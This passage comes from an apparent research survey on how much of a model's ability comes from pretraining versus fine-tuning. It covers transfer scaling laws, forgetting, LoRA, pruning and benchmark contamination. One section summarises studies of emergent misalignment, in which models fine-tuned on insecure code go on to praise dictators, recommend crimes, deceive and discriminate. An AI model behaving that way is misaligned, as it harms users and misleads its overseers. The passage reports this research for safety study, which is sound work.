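The method also adds up its estimates for individual steps, so its estimate for skipping both stages must equal the sum of its estimates for skipping each one. In the first invented case, skipping pretraining, fine-tuning or both lowers the score by 40 points, and no additive method can get all three right. The estimator therefore suits late stages that change the model modestly, and Zhang and colleagues leave its use on very large models as an open question. For pretraining, training a model from scratch is still the more trustworthy test.

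### Pretraining measured in units of task data

Another approach asks how much task data pretraining replaces. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained language models of many sizes to predict code in the programming language Python. They trained some from scratch and pretrained others on ordinary text first. They then found how much extra Python a from-scratch model of the same size would have needed to predict code equally well. They call this amount the effective data transferred, and when Python data were scarce it followed a simple formula:

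D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β.

In this formula, D_T is the effective data transferred and D_F is the fine-tuning data, both in characters. N is the number of weights in the model, excluding those that encode the vocabulary and word positions. For transfer from text to Python, Hernandez and colleagues estimated k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38.

For a model with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives

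D_T = 19,000 × 300,000^0.18 × 40,000,000^0.38 ≈ 19,000 × 9.68 × 774 ≈ 142 million characters.

Pretraining was equivalent to about 475 times as much Python as the model received in fine-tuning. Hernandez and colleagues give a figure of about 1,000 times for the same example when they illustrate the idea on their measured curves, so the formula is better for estimating the order of magnitude than the exact value. With ten times as much Python, D_T rises to only about 215 million characters, or 72 times the fine-tuning data. With the original 300,000 characters and a model ten times larger, D_T would be about 340 million characters.

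Another way to assign credit is to divide D_T by the sum of D_T and D_F, which gives pretraining a 99.8% share in the first example. But this rule values fine-tuning data by volume, and a small amount can matter a great deal. Hernandez and colleagues extrapolated their formula to a model the size of GPT-3 and estimated that pretraining on text alone would be worth 370 million characters of Python. Adding just 300 characters of Python would multiply the effective data by 2.8, yet the rule would give those characters less than a millionth of the credit. Hernandez and colleagues describe the calculation as speculative because it goes far outside the range of their experiments.

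The experiments also show why the value of pretraining depends on model size. When Python data were limited, making a from-scratch model larger eventually stopped helping, while pretrained models kept improving as they grew. In the four-way comparison, this means the gap between B and F widens as the network grows, if the task's data stay the same.

Pretraining can also hurt performance. With more than about 100 million characters of Python to train on, the smallest models (around a million weights) did better when trained from scratch than when pretrained first. Hernandez and colleagues call this "ossification", suggesting that pretraining can leave the weights hard to change in later training. They did not investigate whether better training settings would have prevented it, and large models may behave differently.

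Ordinary web text may contain some code, so part of the apparent transfer could be direct practice at Python. Without fine-tuning, the larger models did about as well as if 0.3% of their text had been Python, so Hernandez and colleagues added that much Python to the text. If hidden Python had been responsible for the original benefit, adding the same amount again should have doubled the effective data, but the effective data increased 4.5 times. They concluded that most of the original benefit was real transfer from text.

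The amount of data effectively transferred depends heavily on how close the pretraining data are to the task. When half the pretraining data were code in other programming languages, k rose to 210,000 and α fell to 0.096, which would raise the effective data transferred in the example above from 142 million characters to about 550 million. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) applies the same kind of law to models that interpret recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Fine-tuning a pretrained model reduced the data needed on all six tasks tested, with the largest reductions on tasks close to the original one of interpreting adults' recordings.

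### What more pretraining cannot supply

The formula of Hernandez and colleagues does not include the amount of pretraining, so it cannot predict how much a longer first stage would help. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, uses a formula that does:

L = (A × p^−α + G) × f^−β + E.

L is the model's prediction error on the task's text, p is the number of pretraining steps, and f is the amount of fine-tuning data. E is the error that no amount of training can remove. A, α and β are constants for each dataset, unrelated to the earlier constants with the same letters. As p grows, the first term in the brackets shrinks towards zero and leaves G, the transfer gap. Only fine-tuning data can reduce the error that comes from the gap.

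Barnett took copies of one 2.8-billion-weight language model from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned them on small samples of five datasets, in 750 training runs.

| Fine-tuning data | Transfer gap (G) | Irreducible error (E) |
|---|---|---|
| Invented biographies from a fictional universe | 2.57 | 0.54 |
| Statistics textbook | 1.31 | 1.37 |
| Emails from the company Enron | 0.60 | 1.37 |
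| Genome of a domestic cat | 0.55 | 2.68 |
| Recent mathematics papers | 0.17 | 1.76 |

The largest gap is for the fictional biographies, whose facts the model could not have learned from real text. With the fitted constants, the pretraining term for this dataset is only about 0.05 at the end of pretraining (143,000 steps), compared with a gap of 2.57, so further pretraining of the same kind would hardly help. Doubling the fine-tuning data would reduce the removable part of the error by about 8%.

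A small gap does not always mean a model has learned a lot from pretraining. The cat genome has a smaller gap than the emails, even though the emails were in the pretraining data and are written in English. Barnett attributes this to the genome's high irreducible error, which suggests that a model of this kind can learn little from it. He tested only one size of model and warns against applying the results to very different ones. Larger models may have smaller gaps.

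The formula also shows why it is awkward to divide the credit between pretraining and fine-tuning. The fine-tuning term multiplies everything in the brackets, so the benefit of an extra pretraining step depends on how much fine-tuning data there is.

*Knowledge Transfer Scaling Laws for 3D Medical Imaging* (2026) finds that transfer between kinds of medical images is asymmetric, so training on one kind may help with a second more than the second helps with the first. A pretraining mixture chosen to account for this asymmetry gave an average error of 0.0451 on one training budget, compared with 0.0799 for a mixture chosen as if there were no transfer between kinds. Parts of the pretraining data can therefore contribute unequally, and most of the benefit may come from one part. Shabanzadeh and Wu (2026), in *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning*, study a much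 simpler statistical model to determine when pretraining improves the scaling law itself and how to pretrain to get that improvement.

### When the task has plenty of data

If pretraining mainly makes up for scarce task data, its effect should shrink where task data are abundant. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) provides evidence on this. It describes how Google researchers developed T5, a model that treats every language task as turning one text into another. They pretrained a network with 220 million weights to fill in missing stretches of English web text, then fine-tuned separate copies on different tasks. They also trained the same network from scratch on each task, for as many steps as in fine-tuning.

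| Task | Both stages (B) | Fine-tuning only (F) | Difference (B − F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE (a set of language-understanding tests) | 83.28 | 66.22 | 17.06 |
| SuperGLUE (a harder set) | 71.36 | 53.04 | 18.32 |
| SQuAD (answering questions about a passage) | 80.88 | 50.31 | 30.57 |
| Summarising news articles | 19.24 | 17.60 | 1.64 |
| Translation, English to Romanian | 27.65 | 24.04 | 3.61 |
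| Translation, English to German | 26.98 | 25.86 | 1.12 |
| Translation, English to French | 39.82 | 39.77 | 0.05 |

Pretraining raised scores on the understanding tests by many points but made almost no difference to translation into French. The French score changed by 0.05, less than the typical variation of 0.09 between repeated runs of the same model. Raffel and colleagues explain that the English–French dataset is so large that pretraining adds little. The largest gain among the three translation datasets was on Romanian, a standard test with fewer examples.

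The gains in translation may also have been small because the pretraining text was English, so the network had to learn to write French, German or Romanian during fine-tuning. This probably reduced the benefit of pretraining for all three languages, and a model pretrained on many languages might have gained more. But it doesn't explain why Romanian gained so much more than French, since both had the same English-only pretraining. The amount of task data fits that pattern better, although translation scores for different languages are not strictly comparable.

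For French, a network trained only on translation did as well as one that had first learned from broad text. This resembles the invented case in which performance was the same with and without pretraining. It supports the narrow reading of that benchmark, though a translation benchmark covers less than translation in general.

The experiment has no separate score for the pretrained network before fine-tuning, so its results are not enough to calculate the Shapley credit. If the pretrained network and the untrained one would both have scored zero on SQuAD, the credit for pretraining would be half of 30.57, or about 15.3 points, and fine-tuning would get the other 65.6. Pretraining would then get less than a fifth of the credit, even though SQuAD is the task where leaving it out lowered the score most. If a clever prompt had instead got 40 points out of the pretrained network, the credit for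 pretraining would rise to about 35.3 points.

Comparing the amount of training in each stage would be even less informative. T5 processed about 34 billion tokens in pretraining and up to 17 billion in fine-tuning on each task. For any task with a full fine-tuning run, this measure would attribute about two-thirds of the result to pretraining, whether pretraining raised the score by 30 points or not at all.

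### Pretraining on the task's own text

Even a large value of B − F doesn't show which part of pretraining helped. Pretraining adds both a large amount of broad text and a different training objective, such as filling in missing words. In *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora*, Krishna, Garg and colleagues (2022) separated the two by pretraining a network only on the text of a task's training examples, without the labels. They then fine-tuned it on the same examples with the labels restored, a method they call self-pretraining.

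They compared it with ordinary pretraining on Wikipedia and books, using the improvement over a network trained only on the labelled examples:

benefit = (self-pretrained − from scratch) ÷ (ordinarily pretrained − from scratch).

A benefit of 100% means that self-pretraining, which uses only the task's own dataset, recovered the whole gain from ordinary pretraining. Across ten classification tasks, a small ELECTRA network had an average benefit of 103.7%, and self-pretraining beat ordinary pretraining on seven of the ten. The task datasets ranged from 27 megabytes to 1.4 gigabytes, while ordinary pretraining used about 16 gigabytes of Wikipedia and books.

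The average makes the result look slightly more uniform than it is. On sorting news stories by topic, the network scored 91.75% from scratch, 94.34% with self-pretraining and 93.72% with ordinary pretraining. Self-pretraining therefore gave 131% of the benefit of ordinary pretraining, but its lead was only 0.62 points. The gains were much larger on PAWS, a test of whether two similar sentences mean the same thing, where the network scored 50.00% from scratch, 97.53% with self-pretraining and 97.30% with ordinary pretraining. Ordinary pretraining thus added 47 points over training on the labels alone, but gave no improvement over self-pretraining on the same task data.

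This is a problem for the four-way comparison, because F depends on how well the developer uses the task's data. A network pretrained and then fine-tuned on only the task's text is still narrow by the standard of its training data. To learn whether a task needed broad text, researchers should compare the tuned model with the best from-scratch model available, including a self-pretrained one.

Pretraining on broad text gave better results on tasks that require more than choosing a category. The table shows the gain from self-pretraining, which uses the task's own text, and the further gain from using Wikipedia and books instead. RoBERTa-base has 110 million weights, compared with 14 million for the small ELECTRA.

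| Task and network | From scratch | Self-pretrained | Ordinarily pretrained | Gain from self-pretraining | Further gain from broad text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), ELECTRA | 65.49 | 78.39 | 82.29 | 12.90 | 3.90 |
| Answering questions about a passage (SQuAD), ELECTRA | 15.82 | 63.01 | 75.96 | 47.19 | 12.95 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (SWAG), ELECTRA | 27.55 | 60.56 | 73.76 | 33.01 | 13.20 |
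| Choosing a sensible continuation (SWAG), RoBERTa-base | 27.95 | 45.18 | 70.37 | 17.23 | 25.19 |

SWAG tests common sense about everyday situations, so it is the closest of these tasks to the Winograd sentences. With the larger network, more than half of the gain on SWAG came from broad text. The breadth of the text therefore still matters to the general reading, apparently most when a task needs knowledge that its own examples do not contain.

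Other results complicate the contrast between narrow and broad text. A network pretrained only on questions and answers from Yahoo Answers averaged 79.53 on the GLUE tests after fine-tuning, compared with 79.43 for ordinary pretraining and 53.20 for no pretraining. A network pretrained on 1.4 gigabytes of Amazon product reviews, about three times as much text as the Yahoo network had, averaged 66.14, possibly because the Yahoo questions cover many subjects while product reviews are more alike. If so, variety matters, but a few hundred megabytes of text may provide enough of it for tests of this kind.

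Krishna and colleagues also found that self-pretrained and ordinarily pretrained networks make different mistakes, even when their overall scores are similar. On MNLI, exactly one of the two was right on 14.8% of the questions, about twice the rate for two networks with the same pretraining. The two kinds of network may be solving the task in partly different ways.

The networks in these experiments were small even for 2022, and Krishna and colleagues warn that the comparison could change with larger networks and more text. They regard GPT-3's ability to do tasks without any fine-tuning as clear evidence that knowledge does transfer from broad text. Self-pretraining also needs a reasonably large task dataset. The smallest they tried was 6.4 megabytes, for recognising names in text, and there the larger network recovered only 40% of the usual gain. The set of sentences used to tune BERT on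 pronouns is far smaller.

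## Testing what a model can still do after fine-tuning

The BERT model tuned on pronoun sentences is narrow in use, but classifying its finished weights also requires knowing whether tuning removed its other abilities or left them unused.

A tester can run the model on unrelated tasks, then retrain it briefly to see whether lost abilities return faster than a new model could learn them. Next, the tester can undo or isolate the changes that tuning made to the weights, and finally check whether tuning changed the model's behaviour outside its speciality.

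### Running the model on other tasks

A low score on an unrelated task doesn't prove that a fine-tuned model has lost an ability, because the model may have no way to output the answer. Developers often replace the last layer of a model like BERT, which scores every word in its vocabulary, with a small new layer that scores only the labels for one task. A model tuned this way to sort film reviews can output only "positive" or "negative", so it would fail a test of filling in missing words even if its earlier layers were unchanged. The tester has to restore the original output layer, or train a new one while holding the other weights fixed, before concluding that the model has lost anything.

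A model can lose abilities during full fine-tuning, because every training step can change every weight and the tuning data do nothing to preserve abilities that the task doesn't use. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. In *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023) found that RoBERTa-base scored 88.0% when tuned only to judge whether a sentence answers a question, but 67.5% on the same task after further tuning on news topics and then film reviews. Guessing would score about 50%, so the later tuning removed more than half of the gain over chance.

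The amount of forgetting varies widely. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists earlier studies in which scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional subjects, fell by about 2% to 10%. According to *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), developers can greatly reduce forgetting by mixing pretraining data into the fine-tuning data, although some forgetting remains because the model's capacity is limited. Two models fine-tuned for the same purpose can therefore differ a great deal in what else they can do.

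Many developers avoid changing the base weights at all. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reviews, freezes each pretrained weight matrix W and learns a small addition to it. Leaving out a scaling factor, the tuned matrix is

W + A × B,

where A has only a few columns and B has the same small number of rows. If W is 1,000 by 1,000, it contains a million weights, but with eight columns in A and eight rows in B, the adapter has only 16,000. Removing the adapter restores the base model exactly.

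Removing a LoRA adapter restores the base model, but while the adapter is attached, the model can perform worse than the base model on other tasks. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on general tests after instruction tuning. With programming instructions, the fully tuned model scored 0.414 and the LoRA model 0.509. With mathematics instructions, the scores were almost the same, at 0.559 and 0.567. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that with some settings, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning did, although their accuracy on the tuned task was nearly identical.

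### Retraining to see what returns

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, tested whether fine-tuning deletes an ability or only suppresses it. They pretrained small language models to write simple stories, some with a plot twist, and then fine-tuned them in several ways to stop writing twists. Next, they trained the models to write twists again, and gave the same training to a control model whose pretraining data contained no stories with twists.

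| Model | Stories with a twist before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned by filtering out twists | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Tuned by filtering and randomisation | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Control, no twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The second model and the control both started with twists in 12% of their stories, so running them without retraining would have shown no difference. After 30 steps of retraining, the second model, which had once written twists, was well ahead. The control had caught up by 3,000 steps. The test therefore needs a control and brief retraining, because long retraining shows only that a network can learn. The percentages are rough. With a third tuning method, the share of stories with a twist rose to 88% after 30 steps and then fell to 50% after 300.

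In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) suggest that abilities can come back because forgetting combines two processes, a reversible loss of access that affects many facts together and a slow erosion of individual facts. When a model learns new facts, its recall of old ones can collapse, recover while training continues on the new facts alone, and only then decline for good. In a pretrained language model, they restored old facts by removing a single direction from each weight update. A specialist model that has lost only access behaves narrowly but still has its other abilities, which erosion would gradually reduce.

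### Isolating the changed weights

Jain and colleagues also looked for where fine-tuning had changed the network. They pretrained a small network to count particular letters in a string, almost always *a*, and then fine-tuned it to count *b*. Some of the fine-tuning strings had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the network could get those right by counting the *a*s and adding one. When they removed just 5 to 15 neurons from the fine-tuned network, it could count *a* again but got worse at counting *b*. They call this small change on top of an existing ability a "wrapper".

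The wrapper was easiest to remove after fine-tuning with a low learning rate. Higher rates sometimes changed the underlying computation, especially when the tuning data offered no shortcut. The networks were tiny, and their tasks were designed to be easy to analyse. The results therefore show only that fine-tuning can sometimes leave an old ability almost intact.

Panigrahi and colleagues found something similar in a real language model, RoBERTa-base. They tuned it on 13 tasks and searched for a small set of weights that could account for each new skill. They then copied only the tuned values of those weights into the pretrained model, a procedure they call grafting. The grafted set was at most 0.01% of the network, or fewer than 8,500 weights. On all 12 tasks tested with the larger training sets, the grafted model kept at least 95% of the tuned model's accuracy. With smaller training sets,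 the figure fell to about 93% on some tasks.

Accuracy slightly overstates how much performance the grafted models keep, because guessing already earns part of the score. On the question task, grafting reduced accuracy from 88.0% to 84.7%, which preserves 96% of the score but 91% of the gain over chance. Even so, a network with 99.99% of its weights at their pretrained values could do most of what the fine-tuned model did. That percentage is not pretraining's share of the credit, because counting weights measures credit no better than counting training tokens does.

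Grafting also made some models less narrow. A model tuned to judge opinions in news articles did poorly on reviews, and the grafted version did at least 5% better. Some of the tuned model's narrowness seems to have come from changes that fitted quirks of its dataset and were hardly needed for the task.

Whether a skill can be isolated in a small set of weights depends on the training method. Panigrahi and colleagues mostly used a simple optimiser (the procedure that turns errors into weight changes). When they tuned on a single task with AdamW, a very common alternative, they found no such set unless they added a penalty for moving weights away from their pretrained values. Failing to isolate a skill therefore doesn't show that tuning has rebuilt the whole network.

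### Knowledge tied to one question format

Even if knowledge survives in the weights, a model may be able to use it for only one kind of task. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) examined this possibility in general language models. They tested 105 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B, from early pretraining to the finished chat model, on 230 simple facts such as the capital of France. They asked for each fact in six formats, with ten wordings per format.

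If a model kept all its facts in a single store, a fact it could retrieve in one format should be available in every other format it could handle. Elhelo and colleagues treated the model as able to handle a format once it reliably retrieved a quarter of the facts that way. The prediction failed for 47.9% of the 1,031 combinations of fact and format they could test, and for 50.3% in a larger model with 32 billion weights. The table gives the smaller model's rates.

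| Format | Facts available by the expected point in training |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 72.3% |
| Judging a statement true or false | 65.3% |
| Answering an open question | 49.7% |
| Filling in a blank | 47.4% |
| Choosing the incorrect answer | 41.9% |
| Completing a sentence | 31.9% |

Some of these failures may be delays, since a model that has only just reached the one-quarter mark is still learning the format and may produce the missing fact later. But the separation was still present at the end of training. In the finished chat model, differences between facts explained 35% of the variation in the log probability of the right answer, and differences between formats explained 3%. The particular pairing of fact and format explained another 23%, which would be close to zero if every format drew equally on one store of facts.

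In tuned specialists, how well knowledge transfers between question formats depends on the direction. Facts the model already knew through sentence completion became available in other formats 62–94% of the time. Facts it knew through either kind of multiple-choice question became available in formats other than true-or-false judgement only 3–42% of the time. This is probably because recognising an answer requires less knowledge than producing one.

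Tuning on pronoun sentences trained BERT to choose between two candidates, so what it learned from those sentences may be of little use for anything else. Most of its knowledge, though, came from filling gaps in ordinary text, which is closer to the formats that transferred well. Poor transfer is therefore a more serious worry for what a specialist learns during tuning than for what it learned before. This is an extrapolation, because Elhelo and colleagues followed general models through training and did not test specialists.

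Their work also gives testers a reason to try several formats, because a model that fails a multiple-choice question may still be able to produce the answer in a sentence. In OLMo-2-7B, they located small groups of components tied to a single fact in a single format. In an experiment on countries' official languages, disabling these groups reduced accuracy on the targeted combinations of fact and format by 29–89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by no more than 8%. Letting the model reason before it answers can also help. When they disabled such groups in Gemma-2-9B and tested it on the locations of landmarks, accuracy fell by 20–72% when the model answered directly and by 12–30% when it reasoned first.

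### Making a model narrow on purpose

Ordinary fine-tuning is not meant to remove a model's existing capabilities. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) studied how to build a truly narrow model, either by training it from scratch on narrow data or by cutting down a general model.

Training from scratch ensures that the model never has the unwanted abilities, but the model may also fail to learn the wanted one. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on strings of 0s and 1s. Each of four simple tasks used a different set of four positions, and the network had to determine whether the number of 1s in them was odd or even. In a composite task, it had to do the same for all sixteen positions. None of the 40 networks trained on the composite task alone learned it within two billion examples. Of 40 trained on all five tasks, 27 learned the composite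 task, typically within 200 million examples. The successful networks probably solved the four small problems in an early layer and combined the results in the next.

This supports part of the general reading, since a narrow skill can depend on broader training even if the finished product has only one use. But Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and point out that self-driving cars do not need training on a broad corpus of text. Translation into French didn't need the broader stage either, since T5 did it equally well with and without pretraining.

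A developer can make a narrow model by pruning a general one. This means deleting neurons or other parts of the network, usually those that matter least to the wanted task, and then training what remains to repair the damage. The pruned model starts with much of what the larger one learned from broad training, whereas a network trained from scratch has to learn everything from the narrow data. Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, to keep only its ability to predict Python code. For a given size and amount of data, the pruned model predicted code better than networks trained from scratch. It also outperformed networks trained by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one's outputs.

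A smaller model isn't necessarily narrower, though. After the repair training, models with randomly deleted parts did about as well as models that had lost their least useful parts, which suggests that the network had no separate set of Python neurons to keep. Michaud and colleagues pruned the toy networks as much as they could while preserving one composite task, but a little more training often restored some of another. When they first trained on the wanted task with a penalty that pushed whole neurons towards zero, they could not recover the unwanted task at any level of pruning. They tested the language models only on Python, so their results do not show that those models had lost their other abilities.

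How well a developer can separate two abilities may depend on the base model's pretraining. Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, trained very small networks to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string. Some networks were trained mostly on one task early on and developed partly separate mechanisms for the two. Disabling one component of these networks reduced accuracy at copying the first symbol to 2% but left accuracy at copying the last at 99%. Other networks were trained on an even mixture throughout and used the same mechanism for both tasks. After being fine-tuned to refuse one task, these networks started refusing the other as well.

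### Broad effects of narrow tuning

Fine-tuning on narrow data can also change how a large model behaves on subjects the data never mention. Betley and colleagues reported this in 2025 after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security flaws. Nadaf (2026) writes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that a model tuned this way begins praising dictators and recommending crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions they had selected and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, so the apparent intention behind the examples seemed to matter more than the code.

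*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) later reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models, training each twice with different random seeds. Only two showed the effect both times, and both had more than 200 billion weights. Copies saved during training showed that the models had usually learned to write insecure code before their other behaviour changed. In five of the seven runs with the effect, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the new skill.

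Early stopping may still leave the model with a higher training error. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried other training schedules and found no strong runs that behaved better in general at a similar or lower training error. This is compatible with the early-stopping result if a model can learn to write insecure code before it has fitted the examples as closely as possible.

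Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, ran a broader comparison, tuning eight open models on 13 datasets. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, and left out test questions from the same field as the tuning data. For each behaviour they calculated

shift = (rate after tuning − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before).

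A model that behaved badly in 20% of its answers before tuning and 60% after would have a shift of 0.5. The average shift ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Models tuned on good answers to the same prompts showed almost no shift, so the prompts did not cause it. Ministral also lost nearly seven percentage points on ability tests, and some of its apparent misbehaviour may have been error.

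Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between model size and average shift, which was 0.217 even for a model with 4 billion weights. Their choice of data may explain part of the difference from the results of Schreiber and Goldstein, who mainly used insecure code. In the newer study, models tuned on insecure code averaged zero on Betley's eight questions, but their rate of discrimination had shifted by 0.18, which a tester using only those questions would have missed.

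All 104 of these tuned models used LoRA adapters, so an adapter can change a model's behaviour on many subjects even though it leaves every base weight intact.

Nadaf's experiments suggest why fine-tuning on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour more broadly. In one model with 14 billion parameters, Nadaf compared internal activity when prompts described the same speaker as reckless or as careful. The difference was similar across four unrelated subjects, even before any harmful tuning. Blocking this pattern during tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to the untuned model raised them to as much as 45.4%. This suggests that tuning uses a general representation of character that the model already has. But blocking the pattern also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour, and in Nadaf's runs, tuning on insecure code produced no more misaligned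 answers than tuning on the version framed as educational.

The effect also depends on details. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once, but this was largely due to differences in response length. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that a tuned behaviour spreads less when the instructions used in training are further from the model's default character. The spread does not have to be harmful. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) recounts that training a model to give 19th-century names for birds made it act as if it came from the 19th century.

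### What this means for safety

The safety argument for narrow AI depends on a specialised model having few other abilities and on its developers knowing what to test. Fine-tuning a general model doesn't guarantee either condition. The model's old abilities may return after a few steps of retraining, and fine-tuning may have changed behaviour that nobody thought to test because it was unrelated to the task.

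A restrictive interface offers some protection. A network that can only choose which of two nouns a pronoun refers to cannot advise anyone to commit a crime, however fine-tuning changed its weights. The misalignment experiments all used models that produce free text. But anyone who has the weights can restore the original output layer, remove an adapter or retrain the model. The protection is therefore much stronger for a model that runs only on a company's servers than for one that anybody can download.

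The risk from recovered abilities also depends on the base model. BERT's unused abilities are harmless, so recovering them would do little damage. A chat model tuned only to translate could keep its skill at programming or its knowledge of chemistry, so its developer should test it as a version of the general model. A translation network trained from scratch has no such abilities to recover. To argue that a tuned model has none either, a developer could use Jain and colleagues' control and show that the tuned model learns a dangerous ability no faster than a comparable model that never had it.

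## Finding task-specific training inside models called general

A model can be wrongly credited with general ability for a result that depended on training for the task. A base model or a chat model may score well on a task without any fine-tuning by the tester, but the developer could have included that kind of task in an earlier stage of training. The apparent zero-shot result would then be partly due to that training.

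### How a task gets into the training data

In the simplest case, the training data contain the test items. A model can then reproduce the answers from memory, so its score is poor evidence of ability. GPT-3's training text, for example, included some Winograd sentences. Test items in the training data may also explain why some researchers found that models learned mathematics from random or even wrong feedback. They saw this mainly in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on well-known public tests, and seldom in Meta's Llama models. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) proposes that Qwen2.5's web-scale pretraining text included the test questions, which would make the reported gains unreliable.

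Li and Flanigan (2024), in *Task Contamination*, distinguish training data that contain the test examples themselves from training data that contain other examples of the same task. A model trained on thousands of film reviews labelled as positive or negative is not doing an unfamiliar task when a tester asks it to label another one, even if that review was not in its training data.

A developer can also aim training at a type of task without using examples from the benchmark. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) uses the term "training on the test task" for any practice that draws on knowledge of the evaluation tasks during training. Qwen's developers put instruction data into pretraining, and the developers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their pretraining text to look more like question answering. Google and Meta used benchmark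 results to help choose the mix of pretraining data for Gemma and Llama 3, which can favour a task even if nobody writes training examples for it.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard task-specific training as cheating. They compare it to training at altitude for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained this way were better prepared. The organisers did not ban the practice, and it became normal.

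If a base model has already been trained on multiple-choice questions during pretraining, its score before fine-tuning is higher. Fine-tuning then appears to add little, and the effect of narrow training is attributed to pretraining. Many developers now add a stage called mid-training, which continues pretraining on a smaller set of data closer to the intended tasks. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) describes earlier work in which mid-training on high-quality reasoning data led to substantial gains in mathematics later. A model can therefore have had a lot of task training before what is called fine-tuning begins.

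### Early evidence from release dates

Li and Flanigan looked for contamination by comparing dates, since a model cannot have learned from a dataset that did not exist when its developer collected the training text. They tested 12 models, from the original GPT-3 to Meta's LLaMA and its descendants, on 16 classification datasets. The dataset was older than the model's training data in 136 of the 192 pairs of model and dataset, and newer in the other 56. For each pair, they checked whether the model did better than always guessing the most common label.

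The models beat the rule significantly more often on the older datasets. On datasets where contamination was impossible, they rarely beat it by a statistically significant margin, with or without examples in the prompt. Li and Flanigan found no correlation between a dataset's release date and a fine-tuned model's accuracy on it (R² = 0.001), which is evidence against the explanation that the newer datasets were harder.

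Dates can raise suspicion but can't prove anything, so the study also searched the small fine-tuning datasets of Alpaca and Vicuna, two models built on LLaMA. Vicuna's data held 33 examples of a test called RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, and Vicuna scored 10.6% higher than LLaMA on it. Alpaca's data held eight examples of classifying film reviews, and its score on that task was 14.6% higher. However, the gains did not closely track the number of examples found. Alpaca's largest gain, 24.2%, came on a dataset for which the search found no examples, though such a search can easily miss examples in an unexpected format.

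These models are now very old, and we can learn little from the result about what current models can do from a prompt. The result still matters for the historical record, because GPT-3's zero-shot and few-shot scores were early evidence that language models had general ability.

### Giving every model the same training

Searching for contamination requires access to the training data, which many developers keep secret. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues avoid the search by fine-tuning every model on the same task data before comparing scores. This should add little to a model already trained for the task, and it can help other models catch up.

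They tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion weights, and split them at November 2023, around the time when technical reports began to mention practices of this kind. The two tests were MMLU and GSM8K, a set of word problems in school mathematics. For each test they fitted the equation

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N.

Here r is the score from guessing, C is pretraining compute, c is the point on the log scale at which scores start to rise above guessing, and α is how fast they rise after that. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' lead over older models with the same pretraining compute.

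That lead was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then trained every model for three passes on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks to prepare it for MMLU, or on about 600,000 mathematics problems to prepare it for GSM8K. Afterwards θ was small and no longer statistically significant on either test. The older models improved a great deal, in many cases from the level of guessing, and the newer ones improved much less.

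To check the explanation, they tried to create the same lead artificially by fine-tuning copies of the older models on the task data. The copies led the originals by slightly more than the newer models had. Further training for both groups removed the lead again.

Another experiment helps to separate practice from memorised answers. ARC and HellaSwag test school knowledge and common sense. Testers usually check which answer a model rates as the most probable continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant lead under this method. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues instead listed the four answers and asked the models to pick one, as MMLU does, a large lead appeared on the same questions. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats. The newer models' lead on MMLU also disappeared when they no longer had to choose from a list, so they were better at multiple-choice questions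 without necessarily knowing more.

The adjustment changes how model families compare. Before it, every Pythia model scored about as well as guessing, and Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better than Pythia and Llama 2. After it, all three families followed nearly the same trend with pretraining compute. On GSM8K, the 56 models moved by an average of 7.7 places in the ranking, and one moved by 21.

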